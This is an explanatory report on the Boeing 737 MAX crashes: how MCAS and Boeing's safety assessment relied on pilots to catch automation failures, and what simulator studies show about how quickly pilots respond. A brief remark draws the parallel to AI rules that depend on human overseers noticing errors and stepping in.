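# Human operators as the backstop for automation failures: the 737 MAX and the oversight of AI

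## The 737 MAX crashes and the pilot's role as backstop

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner, the fourth generation of a family that dates from 1967. It entered passenger service in May 2017. Less than two years later, two of them had crashed within minutes of takeoff, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor activated flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, grounded it in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020.

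Before either crash, Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and it relied on the crew to respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), reported that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement, counter it with their ordinary controls, and follow procedures they knew from memory. This made the pilots a backstop, meaning people whom designers expect to catch and correct an automation failure that the design itself does not handle. Aviation routinely uses backstops, and FAA guidance lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond appropriately to failures if, among other conditions, controls and warnings minimize crew errors. The two crashes cast doubt on how far a design can rely on that assumption.

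### Pitch, elevator and stabilizer

Pitch is an aircraft's nose-up or nose-down attitude. On the 737, the horizontal stabilizer and the elevators control it. The stabilizer is the small wing at the tail, and the elevators are hinged panels along its rear edge that pilots move by pulling or pushing the control column. The stabilizer itself also pivots through about 17 degrees, driven by a single electric motor, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety committee's final report on Lion Air 610.

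The stabilizer's angle, called stabilizer trim, sets the pitch the aircraft tends to hold when nobody touches the column. If the stabilizer is too far toward nose-down, the pilot has to keep pulling the column, which moves the elevators, to stay level. The further out the stabilizer is, the harder the pilot has to pull. The FAA (2020), in the summary of its review of the MAX, found that several MCAS commands in a row could move the stabilizer so far that the crew could not compensate with the elevators alone. When the pilot lets go of the column, the elevators return to neutral, but the stabilizer stays where it is until a pilot or a computer moves it.

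Pilots can move the stabilizer with switches on their control wheels, which run an electric motor, or by hand with a pair of large trim wheels beside the center console. Automatic systems drive the same motor. Two cutout switches on the console disconnect it, and after that only the trim wheels work.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering airlines a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. The larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward.

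The change affected how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing's tests and analysis showed that the new engines and their casings tended to pitch the nose up further when the angle was already high. The control column would also have felt lighter as pilots pulled toward a stall or through a steep turn, where FAA rules require a heavier pull.

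Accounts differ on how serious this was. The House committee's staff described aerodynamic instability and the risk of a stall. The FAA described insufficient feel in the control column, in small parts of the flight envelope that airliners do not normally enter. After the crashes, its tests with Boeing confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall behavior met the rules with or without MCAS. These results favor the FAA's narrower description, but the MAX still could not have been certified without MCAS or something comparable.

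Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then turned to software. It added MCAS to the 737's existing speed trim system, which makes small automatic adjustments to the stabilizer while a pilot flies by hand. As the angle of attack rose, MCAS would trim the stabilizer toward nose-down, so the pilot would have to pull harder to keep raising the nose. The first version operated only in the middle of the aircraft's speed range. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move farther to have the same effect.

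### MCAS as first delivered

The original software activated when three conditions were met. A pilot had to be flying by hand, with the autopilot off. The flaps, the panels that extend from the wing for takeoff and landing, had to be fully retracted. The measured angle of attack had to exceed a threshold that varied with speed. On an ordinary departure, the first two conditions can be met within a couple of minutes of takeoff.

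MCAS then moved the stabilizer toward nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by as much as 2.5 degrees at low speed. A full command took a little over nine seconds, which fits the nine- and ten-second movements on the flight recorders. If the high angle of attack was real and the pilot then lowered the nose, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its original position.

The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels. Doing so also reset the software. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS issued a new nose-down command. KNKT traced this to an assumption that crews would use the switches to bring the aircraft completely back into trim. Each new command started from the stabilizer's current position, so incomplete corrections accumulated. For example, if MCAS moves the stabilizer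 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot restores only 1.5, the aircraft is 3.5 degrees out of trim after the second command and 4.5 after the third.

Boeing also had to disable an older protection while MCAS was active. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column cut off nose-down trim, but MCAS was designed to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling. Pulling back, a pilot's natural response when the nose drops, therefore no longer stopped the stabilizer.

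MCAS relied on only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. These sensors are small vanes on either side of the forward fuselage. The plane also has two flight control computers, but only one ran MCAS on any given flight, using the vane on its own side. The computers alternated between flights, so a faulty vane might trigger MCAS on one flight and not on the next. The software did not compare the two vanes, even when their readings differed by more than real airflow could explain.

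### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On 28 October 2018 mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement was off by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated repeatedly until the crew used the cutout switches, and they landed safely. Their defect report did not mention that they had used the switches, or that the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, had vibrated the captain's column throughout the flight. On the morning of 29 October another crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610 and got the same false reading. They countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few commands. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

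Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019. Shortly after liftoff, its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, some 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS began trimming nose-down once the flaps were retracted. This crew did discuss the cutout switches, and the recorder data indicate that they used them, but by then the aircraft was already out of trim. The data are consistent with the trim motor being reconnected shortly before the crash. One more automatic nose-down command followed, and the aircraft struck the ground near the settlement of Ejere six minutes after takeoff. All 157 people on board died.

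### Three jobs for a backstop

Calling the pilots the backstop could refer to at least three different tasks, which make very different demands on them.

- **Continuous monitoring.** The person watches the automation while it works and compares what it does with what it ought to do. A pilot who checks altitude and heading while the autopilot flies has this job. It takes steady attention, mostly to a machine that is behaving well.
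- **Alarm response.** The equipment detects the trouble and signals it, and the person carries out a prepared response. The stick shaker works this way when its sensor is sound: the column vibrates, and the pilot begins a stall recovery that the manuals set out.
- **Unannounced rescue.** The automation fails and no signal identifies the failure. The person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is from its effects, choose a remedy and apply it while there is still time.

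The same pilot may do all three in one flight, so the distinction applies to particular failures more than to people. The MAX relied on unannounced rescue for an unwanted MCAS activation, because its flight deck had no alert for that event. In 2012 Boeing had sketched a warning light for when MCAS failed to activate, whereas in the crashes MCAS activated when it should not have. Boeing dropped the light, and one of its chief engineers later told Congress that the existing light for the speed trim system covered the function. In an internal email of May 2014, which the House committee obtained, a Boeing employee wrote that an MCAS failure would count as "minor" if the aircraft announced it and "major" if it did not, then asked what a crew would do with the information anyway.

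The alert closest to being useful was AOA DISAGREE, which should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack vanes differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About a fifth of airlines had chosen that display, but Lion Air had not. The message would not have named MCAS even if it had appeared. Boeing treated the alert as supplementary information, and its checklist contained no actions for the crew. The flight manual and the crew's training did not mention MCAS either.

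The pilots had to recognize the failure from its effects. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots would recognize unintended trim from the turning of the trim wheels, the change in flight path or the growing force on the column. The wheels are large and spin next to the pilots' legs, but they turn whenever the stabilizer moves. The speed trim system moves it most often during takeoff and climb, so pilots were used to seeing the wheels turn in the phase of flight where both crews got into trouble. Boeing had also expected crews to identify a *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, but MCAS worked in bursts, with pauses after the pilots trimmed.

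The false reading also set off the stick shaker and, on the Lion Air flights, messages that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. None of these alerts concerned the stabilizer. The crew of flight 610 started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds, and KNKT found that they never identified the runaway stabilizer. When a failure has no alarm of its own, alarms about other problems can make it harder to notice.

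### What a design may assume about its operators

Investigators still disagree about whether better flying would have saved the aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded from the previous night's safe landing that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could resolve it using existing procedures. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the Ethiopian investigators' final report, gave repeated MCAS commands from a false sensor reading as the probable cause, according to the summary in SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments, an unusual step, after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the report. It accepted that MCAS had started the emergency but held that the crew's handling of trim and thrust was also a cause. The French investigators also faulted the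 crew's actions.

The FAA's inference rested on a single flight. Of the three crews whose flights the NTSB examined, only one landed. Three flights are far too few to show what an average crew would do, but they make the FAA's confidence look premature. Even if the NTSB was right about the Ethiopian pilots, a manufacturer sells the same aircraft to many airlines and does not choose who flies it. Pilots differ in experience and training, and some will face the failure when they are performing below their usual standard. The crashes therefore raise a broader question than how these two crews performed, which is how much attention, knowledge, speed and skill a design may assume in the people expected to step in when it fails.

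Some rules for artificial intelligence allow a system to operate only if a person oversees it and can step in. These rules also depend on someone noticing the error and being able to act in time.

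## How the safety assessment relied on pilots

Boeing formally relied on the crew in its safety assessment, the structured analysis of what can fail, how badly and how often, that a manufacturer submits to get an aircraft certified. The assessment determines how much protection engineers must build in against each failure. Boeing factored in the pilots' response before judging how bad an unwanted MCAS activation would be, so engineers had to build in little protection against it.

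### From a failure to a permitted probability

US airworthiness rules trade severity against frequency. A failure that merely inconveniences passengers may happen often, and one that destroys the aircraft should practically never happen. Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 25.1309) sets this requirement for the systems on large airliners. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), an advisory circular better known by its number, AC 25.1309-1A, described one way of meeting it. Manufacturers could choose another way, but the circular shows the general logic:

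1. Engineers list what a system does and how each function could go wrong, including by operating when it should not. This is called a functional hazard assessment.
2. They judge the effect on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers. They take into account what the crew would probably do about it, and anything else that would ease or worsen the situation.
3. They give the failure a hazard classification according to that effect.
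4. The classification fixes how often the failure may occur, as a probability per flight hour.
5. They show that the design stays within the limit. If it does not, they have to add protection, such as a second sensor, a monitor that shuts the system down, or a warning.

Engineers account for pilots when they judge the effect of a failure. The circular let a manufacturer take credit for correct crew action if the crew could overcome the failure in the time available, without neglecting other safety tasks and without "exceptional pilot skill or strength". The FAA did not consider it feasible to put a number on crew error, so the credit was all or nothing, and a manufacturer could take full credit for any task that it could realistically expect a crew to perform correctly. Engineers might give a component in the same analysis a failure rate of one in a million hours, but they in effect treated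 a pilot's failure rate on a reasonable task as zero.

Two sets of severity classes were in use when Boeing developed the MAX. The 1988 circular had three: minor, major and catastrophic. A 2002 draft revision, known as the Arsenal draft, added a fourth, hazardous, between major and catastrophic. The FAA did not formally issue the draft, but both the FAA and the European regulator accepted manufacturers' proposals to use it, according to Wikipedia's *AC 25.1309-1*. The 1988 text stayed in place until 2024.

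| Hazard classification | Permitted probability per flight hour, AC 25.1309-1A (1988) | Permitted probability per flight hour, Arsenal draft (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | May be "probable": more than 10⁻⁵ | May be "probable": more than 10⁻⁵ |
| Major | "Improbable": 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) or less | "Remote": 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | No such class; the worst major failures should be rarer than the others | "Extremely remote": 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) or less |
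| Catastrophic | "Extremely improbable": 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) or less | "Extremely improbable": 10⁻⁹ or less |

Sassofia (2021), a training company, explains the four-class scale by how often each kind of failure might occur. A major failure might happen once in the life of one aircraft, a hazardous one once in the life of the whole fleet, and a catastrophic one probably never. Reclassifying a failure from catastrophic to major raises its maximum allowed probability by a factor of 10,000.

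The circular also had a rule that did not depend on arithmetic. It told engineers to assume that any single component could fail on any flight, however reliable it was, and that such a failure should not prevent a safe landing. This practically excluded a design in which one faulty part could cause a catastrophe. For major failures the position was softer. (The same passage warned against single failures that significantly reduce the crew's ability to cope, but major failures by definition do something close to that.)

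It is not entirely clear which edition Boeing used. The NTSB named the 1988 circular as the guidance for the MAX's assessments, but Boeing's scale included "hazardous" and called major failures "remote", which are the Arsenal draft's terms. The fullest examination of the paperwork came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities that the FAA convened after the second crash. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had combined parts of several guidance documents and followed none in full. The team saw no certification document that recorded which parts applied. The choice of edition made little difference for a major failure, since the limit was 10⁻⁵ either way.

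### Boeing's four assumptions

Boeing told the NTSB that it had made these four assumptions, among others, when it assessed MCAS failures:

1. Crews readily recognize an uncommanded input and can counteract it by moving the flight controls "in the normal sense", with no need for a specific procedure.
2. Counteracting the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot acts immediately to reduce or eliminate heavier control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
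4. The crew follows trained memory procedures to eliminate or mitigate the failure.

Much of this language comes from the rules. Section 25.671 covers control systems in general, including the failures they must withstand. Section 25.672 covers systems that augment stability, such as MCAS, and requires a design that lets pilots make an initial correction without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching off the faulty part or by overriding it with normal control movements. The third assumption follows the FAA's flight test guide, AC 25-7C, almost word for word. According to the guide, heavy forces after a failure will not last, because the pilot will trim them away. The fourth relies on section 25.1309, which gives general permission to count crew procedures.

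The NTSB accepted that the assumptions were consistent with sections 25.671 and 25.672 and with the flight test guide. But section 25.672 requires that it be possible for a pilot to counteract the failure, while Boeing's first assumption is a prediction that pilots will recognize it. An aircraft can meet this requirement even if the prediction is wrong, for instance if the crew has a switch that stops the movement but does not realize that the stabilizer is moving. The rule also refers only to initial counteraction, which fits a failure that happens once better than one that returns five seconds after each correction.

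The FAA circular also tied the credit for correct crew action to paragraph (c) of section 25.1309, which requires suitable warnings and a design that minimizes crew errors. A manufacturer was therefore supposed to earn that credit through cockpit design.

### The "major" rating and the single sensor

Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in the normal flight envelope as a major failure, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as one command allowed. On Boeing's scale, a major failure could reduce control capability or redundancy, or add to the crew's workload. The classification took the crew's response into account. Boeing told the NTSB in 2019 that its reasons were that pilots would notice the movement, would treat continuous movement as a runaway stabilizer, and could return to steady level flight with the column alone or with stabilizer trim.

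The rating reduced how much analysis Boeing had to do. According to KNKT's final report, as quoted by AirInsight, only hazardous and catastrophic failures required two of the more rigorous methods, failure modes and effects analysis and fault tree analysis. The first traces how the failure of each component would affect the aircraft. The second starts from a bad outcome and works back to every combination of faults that could cause it. Either method could have led engineers to the angle-of-attack vane and to everything else that a false reading from it sets off.

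Boeing did rate one MCAS failure condition as hazardous, but JATR criticized how Boeing met the stricter limit for that rating. Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failure by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope. With that factor, a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour becomes 10⁻⁷. JATR called this nonstandard because the flight test guide gives the 10⁻³ figure for choosing which handling tests to fly, not for calculating how safe a system is.

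The JATR findings suggest that MCAS probably inherited its single sensor from the speed trim system, and that the rating gave nobody a reason to replace it. The speed trim system, to which Boeing added MCAS, already ran on a single channel. JATR also reported a perception that Boeing's hazard assessments documented designs that engineers had already settled, and the assessments covering MCAS were updates of reports on the previous 737. KNKT linked the sensor more directly to the rating. In a passage quoted by AirlineRatings, it found that incorrect assumptions about the crew's response, together with an incomplete review of the cockpit effects, led to reliance on a single sensor being "deemed appropriate".

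JATR also found that MCAS had no features to keep the effects of a failure within its classification, such as comparing sensors to reject a faulty one or limiting how far the software could move the stabilizer. The three design issues that the FAA put first in its own review correspond closely to this finding: the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim they could apply. Keeping the effects of an unwanted activation no worse than major therefore depended largely on the pilot. JATR noted that Boeing's internal instructions for safe design called for engineers to consider eliminating a hazard, or mitigating it with design features or warnings, before relying on pilot action.

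Some critics think Boeing should have chosen a higher rating even by its own method. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an aviation analyst's article, argues for "hazardous" because pulling back on the column no longer stopped the nose-down trim. This is a good argument because it directly undermines the first assumption. On the MAX, the pilot also had to use the trim switches. A hazardous rating in normal flight would have set the limit at 10⁻⁷, with no reduction for rare flight conditions, and a single vane would have had to meet that limit by itself.

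### What the simulator test left out

Boeing checked its rating with pilots in an engineering simulator. According to the NTSB, Boeing made the stabilizer move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*, which describes a Boeing presentation from December 2018, adds that the test used one MCAS activation. The pilots recovered by pulling back on the column and did not need the cutout switches.

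Boeing did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, so the simulator did not activate the stick shaker or show alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not mention these effects either. All of them occurred on both accident flights and on the Lion Air flight the night before the first accident.

Boeing said it wanted to see how pilots responded to an unwanted activation regardless of the cause. This is somewhat reasonable, because a computer fault might also move the stabilizer, and engineers cannot simulate every fault that could do so. But the cause determined what else the crew would see, hear and feel. The test therefore showed that pilots could control the aircraft after one activation when nothing else was wrong. It was decent evidence that the column was strong enough to counter a single command. The rating also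 depended on pilots recognizing the problem, and the test provided very little evidence that they would do so amid many other warnings.

The NTSB's 2019 analysis centered on the effect of multiple alerts. It cited research in which competing alerts overloaded people mentally and narrowed their attention, so they responded late or dealt with the wrong thing first. It compared the crashes with Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 lost over the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators had found that a succession of failure messages did not help that crew identify the blocked airspeed probes. None of the three MAX crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and neither accident crew began the runaway stabilizer procedure when MCAS first activated. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts would affect pilots.

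JATR found that the assessment missed such obvious effects partly because of how regulators certify a modified aircraft. The manufacturer examines what it has changed and whatever the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so Boeing did not re-examine them, although MCAS now depended on them. It carried over its old assumptions about how crews would respond to a false reading.

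Boeing's analysis of combined failures had a similar gap. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives a false reading. Boeing already considered that combination catastrophic, so it saw no need to revise the analysis when it added MCAS. According to JATR, Boeing did not evaluate other sensor failures, including a false reading from one sensor, which occurred on both accident flights.

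The NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing repeat the relevant assessments with every possible alert included, and to require the same for all other airliner types certified in the United States. It also asked for validated methods of testing manufacturers' assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found no method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design, and had judged the existing qualitative methods not very satisfactory.

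### The low-speed version

When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016, it raised the limit of a single command to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the figure in the original safety analysis. A change that large would seem to call for a new assessment, but accounts of what Boeing did are hard to reconcile.

The NTSB reported that pilots evaluated the change in a motion simulator and that Boeing kept the "major" classification. AirlineRatings, summarizing KNKT's report, writes that because of this classification Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations in a simulator. Both accounts may be true if the pilots flew the new version without its worst failure. Either way, the written assessment contained little about the change. According to JATR, revision C of the software requirements contained only the high-speed values, which the 767 military tanker had also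 used. Revision D added the low-speed values during flight testing, and Boeing certified the aircraft with revision E. The safety assessment covered the requirements only up to revision C, and JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after that.

Boeing left the assessment as it was partly because it regarded high speed as the critical case, so adding low speeds did not seem to make the worst outcome worse. It also concluded that several unwanted activations were no worse than one, because the crew would bring the aircraft back into trim after each.

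The second reason depended heavily on the third assumption, that pilots promptly trim away any heavy force. If pilots did not fully correct each command, the limit of 2.5 degrees per command did not limit the total movement. Satcom Guru saw no reason not to count repeated activations as unlimited authority, and therefore as a hazardous failure. JATR observed that neither accident crew appeared to have taken the immediate action that Boeing assumed. Boeing treated repeated commands as harmless, so its analysis left out the feature of MCAS that depended most on pilots responding reliably.

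### What can be said for Boeing

Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions to assess flight control hazards on all its models. The FAA approved the resulting hazard classifications, and its circular explicitly allowed credit for crew action. Satcom Guru, though highly critical of MCAS, credits Boeing's traditional assumption about runaway trim with sixty years of success on jets from the 707 to the 767. An engineer who applied the usual method to the MAX was doing what colleagues and regulators had long considered sound.

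That record is weaker support than it looks, however, because it comes mostly from aircraft on which pulling the column, a pilot's first instinct, stopped the trim. Crews' success on those aircraft doesn't show that they would cope with a runaway stabilizer after Boeing changed the design so that pulling the column no longer stopped the trim.

The FAA's approval is also weaker evidence than it sounds. JATR found that the agency received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The detailed analysis and important assumptions stayed in internal Boeing documents. Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the low-speed expansion of MCAS. The FAA at first kept the MCAS system safety documents for its own review, but later handed them over to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. JATR's members believed that closer FAA involvement would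 probably have led to a safer design.

If the defense is right that Boeing's assumptions were normal, other companies' aircraft may depend on them too. The NTSB drew this conclusion when it asked for a review of all US-certified airliners and a notice to foreign regulators.

### The circularity

The safety assessment of MCAS was circular. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted activation and stop it, so it expected the effects to be modest and rated the failure as "major." Under that rating, Boeing did not have to run the analyses most likely to reveal the other effects of a false sensor reading in the cockpit, and it had no reason to add a second sensor. But those analyses could have tested the assumption about pilots, and a second sensor would have protected the passengers if the assumption was wrong.

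If the pilots failed to handle the fault, the outcome would be catastrophic, but the aircraft had only the protection that engineers provide against a major failure. The fault was allowed to occur 10,000 times as often as the limit for a catastrophic failure. The lack of warnings made the pilots more likely to fail, and Boeing had judged it acceptable partly because it expected them to handle the fault.

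The FAA's definitions should have made it harder to rely on pilots in this way. The 1988 circular describes the more severe major failures, roughly those that the Arsenal draft calls hazardous, as ones in which workload or distress means that "the crew could not be relied on to perform its tasks accurately or completely". A hazard classification is therefore supposed to establish, among other things, whether the crew can be relied on. Boeing largely assumed that it could, and supported that assumption with a simulator test that left out much of the workload.

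Every safety assessment has to assume something about pilots. Crews deal with engine failures and lost instruments as part of the job, and if engineers rated every fault as though nobody would respond, much ordinary equipment would need the same protection as a critical flight control. Under the circularity argument, engineers can still make such assumptions, but they should not let one set a fault's rating without also asking what happens if it is false.

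Two of the JATR recommendations would have engineers ask that question. JATR recommended that the FAA examine every major hazard that depends mainly on crew action and determine whether it could be catastrophic. It also recommended that manufacturers test cases in which pilots do not do what the assessment assumes, such as when a pilot does not trim out the failure. On the MAX, such a test would have let the nose-down commands accumulate until the stabilizer had moved too far for the elevators to counter.

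## How quickly pilots recognize and respond to a failure

Pilots had to stop an unwanted MCAS activation quickly, because the stabilizer kept moving while they worked out what was wrong. A pilot's response time consists of recognition time, which is how long it takes to notice and identify a failure, and reaction time, which is how long it then takes to start the right action. Boeing allowed about four seconds for both together. Most response times that researchers have measured in simulators are longer, though their experiments did not involve MCAS.

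### Where the four seconds came from

The figure comes from FAA guidance for test flights. Test pilots check whether an aircraft stays controllable after a flight control or autopilot fault by letting the fault develop for a set time before they correct it. The delay represents the time an ordinary pilot would take to respond.

The FAA sets out these waits in its flight test guide and in *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), its circular on autopilots and related systems. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), summarizes the circular's numbers as at least one second for recognition, then one to three seconds for reaction, depending on the phase of flight. The underlying regulation, *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329*, is vaguer and assumes only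 that the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time".

A fixed wait is a sensible way to test an aircraft, because every test pilot lets the fault continue for the same time before responding. But JATR found that manufacturers seemed to use the same numbers as a design assumption, expecting an airline pilot to respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. Unlike a test pilot, who knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, an airline pilot on a scheduled flight isn't expecting one.

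JATR found no studies supporting the FAA's recognition and reaction times, and could not establish what they were based on. The three-second reaction time is decades old. JATR pointed to an autopilot circular from July 1968, when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. Autopilots have since become more reliable and cockpit alerts have improved, so JATR doubted that pilots still watch the automation as closely.

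According to the guidance, recognition time varies with the failure, but a manufacturer has to justify the recognition time it assumes only if that time is less than one second. It does not have to show that one second is enough for a failure that is hard to identify. The FAA still lists the circular as active.

### How far the stabilizer moves in the meantime

MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds. According to JATR, the reasoning on the MAX was that the stabilizer would move only a little over one degree before the pilot responded, and that the pilot should have no trouble overcoming that. If the pilot responds more slowly, the stabilizer moves farther, until MCAS stops by itself.

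| Time until the pilot responds | Movement with no limit | With the original limit of 0.6 degrees | With the later limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 1.08 degrees | 0.6 degrees | 1.08 degrees |
| 8 seconds | 2.16 degrees | 0.6 degrees | 2.16 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 2.70 degrees | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The two limits come from Boeing documents that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained. Under the original limit, MCAS finished moving the stabilizer in 2.2 seconds, before the assumed four seconds were up, so a pilot who responded later than that faced no more movement from a single activation. After the low-speed extension, one activation could last 9.3 seconds, and each second of delay within that time added 0.27 degrees of stabilizer movement. The extension made the pilot's response time matter much more, but Boeing described reaction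 times in virtually the same words in its internal requirements documents before and after the change.

Boeing also used a short interval to show that the MAX was controllable when out of trim. Section 25.255 of the regulations calls for tests after three seconds of unwanted trim movement. Boeing used 0.6 degrees of movement, based on the electric trim's rate of 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps up. Three seconds at the MCAS rate would have moved the stabilizer 0.81 degrees, and a full MCAS activation at low speed moved it about four times as far as the 0.6 degrees Boeing used. JATR questioned whether three seconds was appropriate for an automatic trim system when the pilot has to detect the failure.

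This arithmetic covers only one activation, and a crew had to respond to each new one. In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot noticed MCAS undoing his trim inputs during a low-speed maneuver. An engineer wrote to a colleague that he did not think this was a safety matter, except that pilots could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Boeing concluded that it did not need to redesign MCAS to deal with false sensor readings.

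Pilots can also react to a failure without recognizing it. The Lion Air 610 crew kept countering MCAS without ever identifying a runaway stabilizer. Measuring only the time to their first press of the trim switch would have missed this, their main difficulty. The House committee describes the four seconds as the time in which pilots are supposed to recognize a runaway and complete the procedure for it, but the FAA's test guidance covers only when they begin to recover.

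### The ten-second result in Boeing's simulator

Boeing had its own evidence that some pilots would need longer. On 1 November 2012, one of its engineers emailed two test pilots about recent simulator sessions in which the stabilizer had run away during a wind-up turn, which the pilot gradually tightens. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognized the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the condition "catastrophic".

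The engineer asked whether pilots trained on the system would respond quickly enough to justify a "hazardous" rating, or whether the failure should be rated catastrophic on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". The pilot who had reacted faster replied that more analysis was needed, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

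Boeing recorded the result in six internal coordination sheets between 2015 and 2018. It gave about four seconds as a typical reaction time and classified a response of more than ten seconds as catastrophic, because the pilot could no longer stop the aircraft from going too fast. It rated the failure as hazardous, provided that pilots were trained to recognize the runaway and worked as a team. Four seconds may be faster than typical. The 2012 email describes one quick pilot and one slow one, so if Boeing relied only on those sessions, the figure came from a single pilot.

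The simulated failure differed from what happened on the accident flights. The coordination sheets describe a stabilizer that ran until the pilot used the cutout switches. MCAS as first designed would have stopped after 0.6 degrees, so the simulated runaway presumably went well beyond a single normal activation. Airline pilots also rarely have reason to fly a wind-up turn. The result shows that a professional test pilot could take more than twice as long as Boeing assumed, but it does not show that a ten-second delay would destroy a MAX on an ordinary climb. Aviation Week treats ten seconds as a certification threshold for a catastrophic failure, but the FAA defines that category by deaths and the loss of the aircraft, not by reaction time.

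At least four Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf prepared, reviewed, approved or received the coordination sheets containing this information. Boeing told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing any of the sheets with the FAA, and the committee found no sign that airlines or their pilots knew of the result. According to the committee, no specific rule required the employees to pass it on.

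Senior managers on the program did not know either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said he first heard of it while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, also said he had been unaware. Teal added that he had always known a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene, and the FAA's administrator gave a similar answer when the committee asked what the agency had known. These answers are true, but they don't address the problem that a pilot can intervene too late, as the second test pilot did.

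### Measured response times

Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), researchers at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, reviewed research on pilot performance for the FAA in *Human Factors Information and Processes*. They found little published data on response times, partly because manufacturers treat their own measurements as proprietary. In the studies they did find, response times varied widely depending on what the pilot had to do.

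**Alerts that demand immediate action.** In the early 1980s Boucek and colleagues ran simulator studies on one aircraft type. Pilots took two to three seconds to detect an alert, five to six to decide what to do, and one to two to start doing it, for a total of eight to eleven seconds. That is two to three times Boeing's allowance. In eight seconds MCAS would have moved the stabilizer 2.16 degrees, and by eleven it would have reached its limit. The simulator pilots also had an alert for the problem itself, which the MAX crews did not.

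**Collision-avoidance instructions.** An airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In a 1989 simulator study by Chappell and colleagues, pilots took one to seven seconds after that instruction to make their first control input. With a later prototype, pilots received a traffic warning 40 seconds before the instruction and went through several encounters. They then typically responded in less than two seconds, but took longer than normal when the system reversed its instruction, for instance from descend to climb.

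The FAA's manual for the collision-avoidance system allows the pilot five seconds to begin a maneuver, even though the system tells the pilot what to do. Boeing allowed one second less for an MCAS failure.

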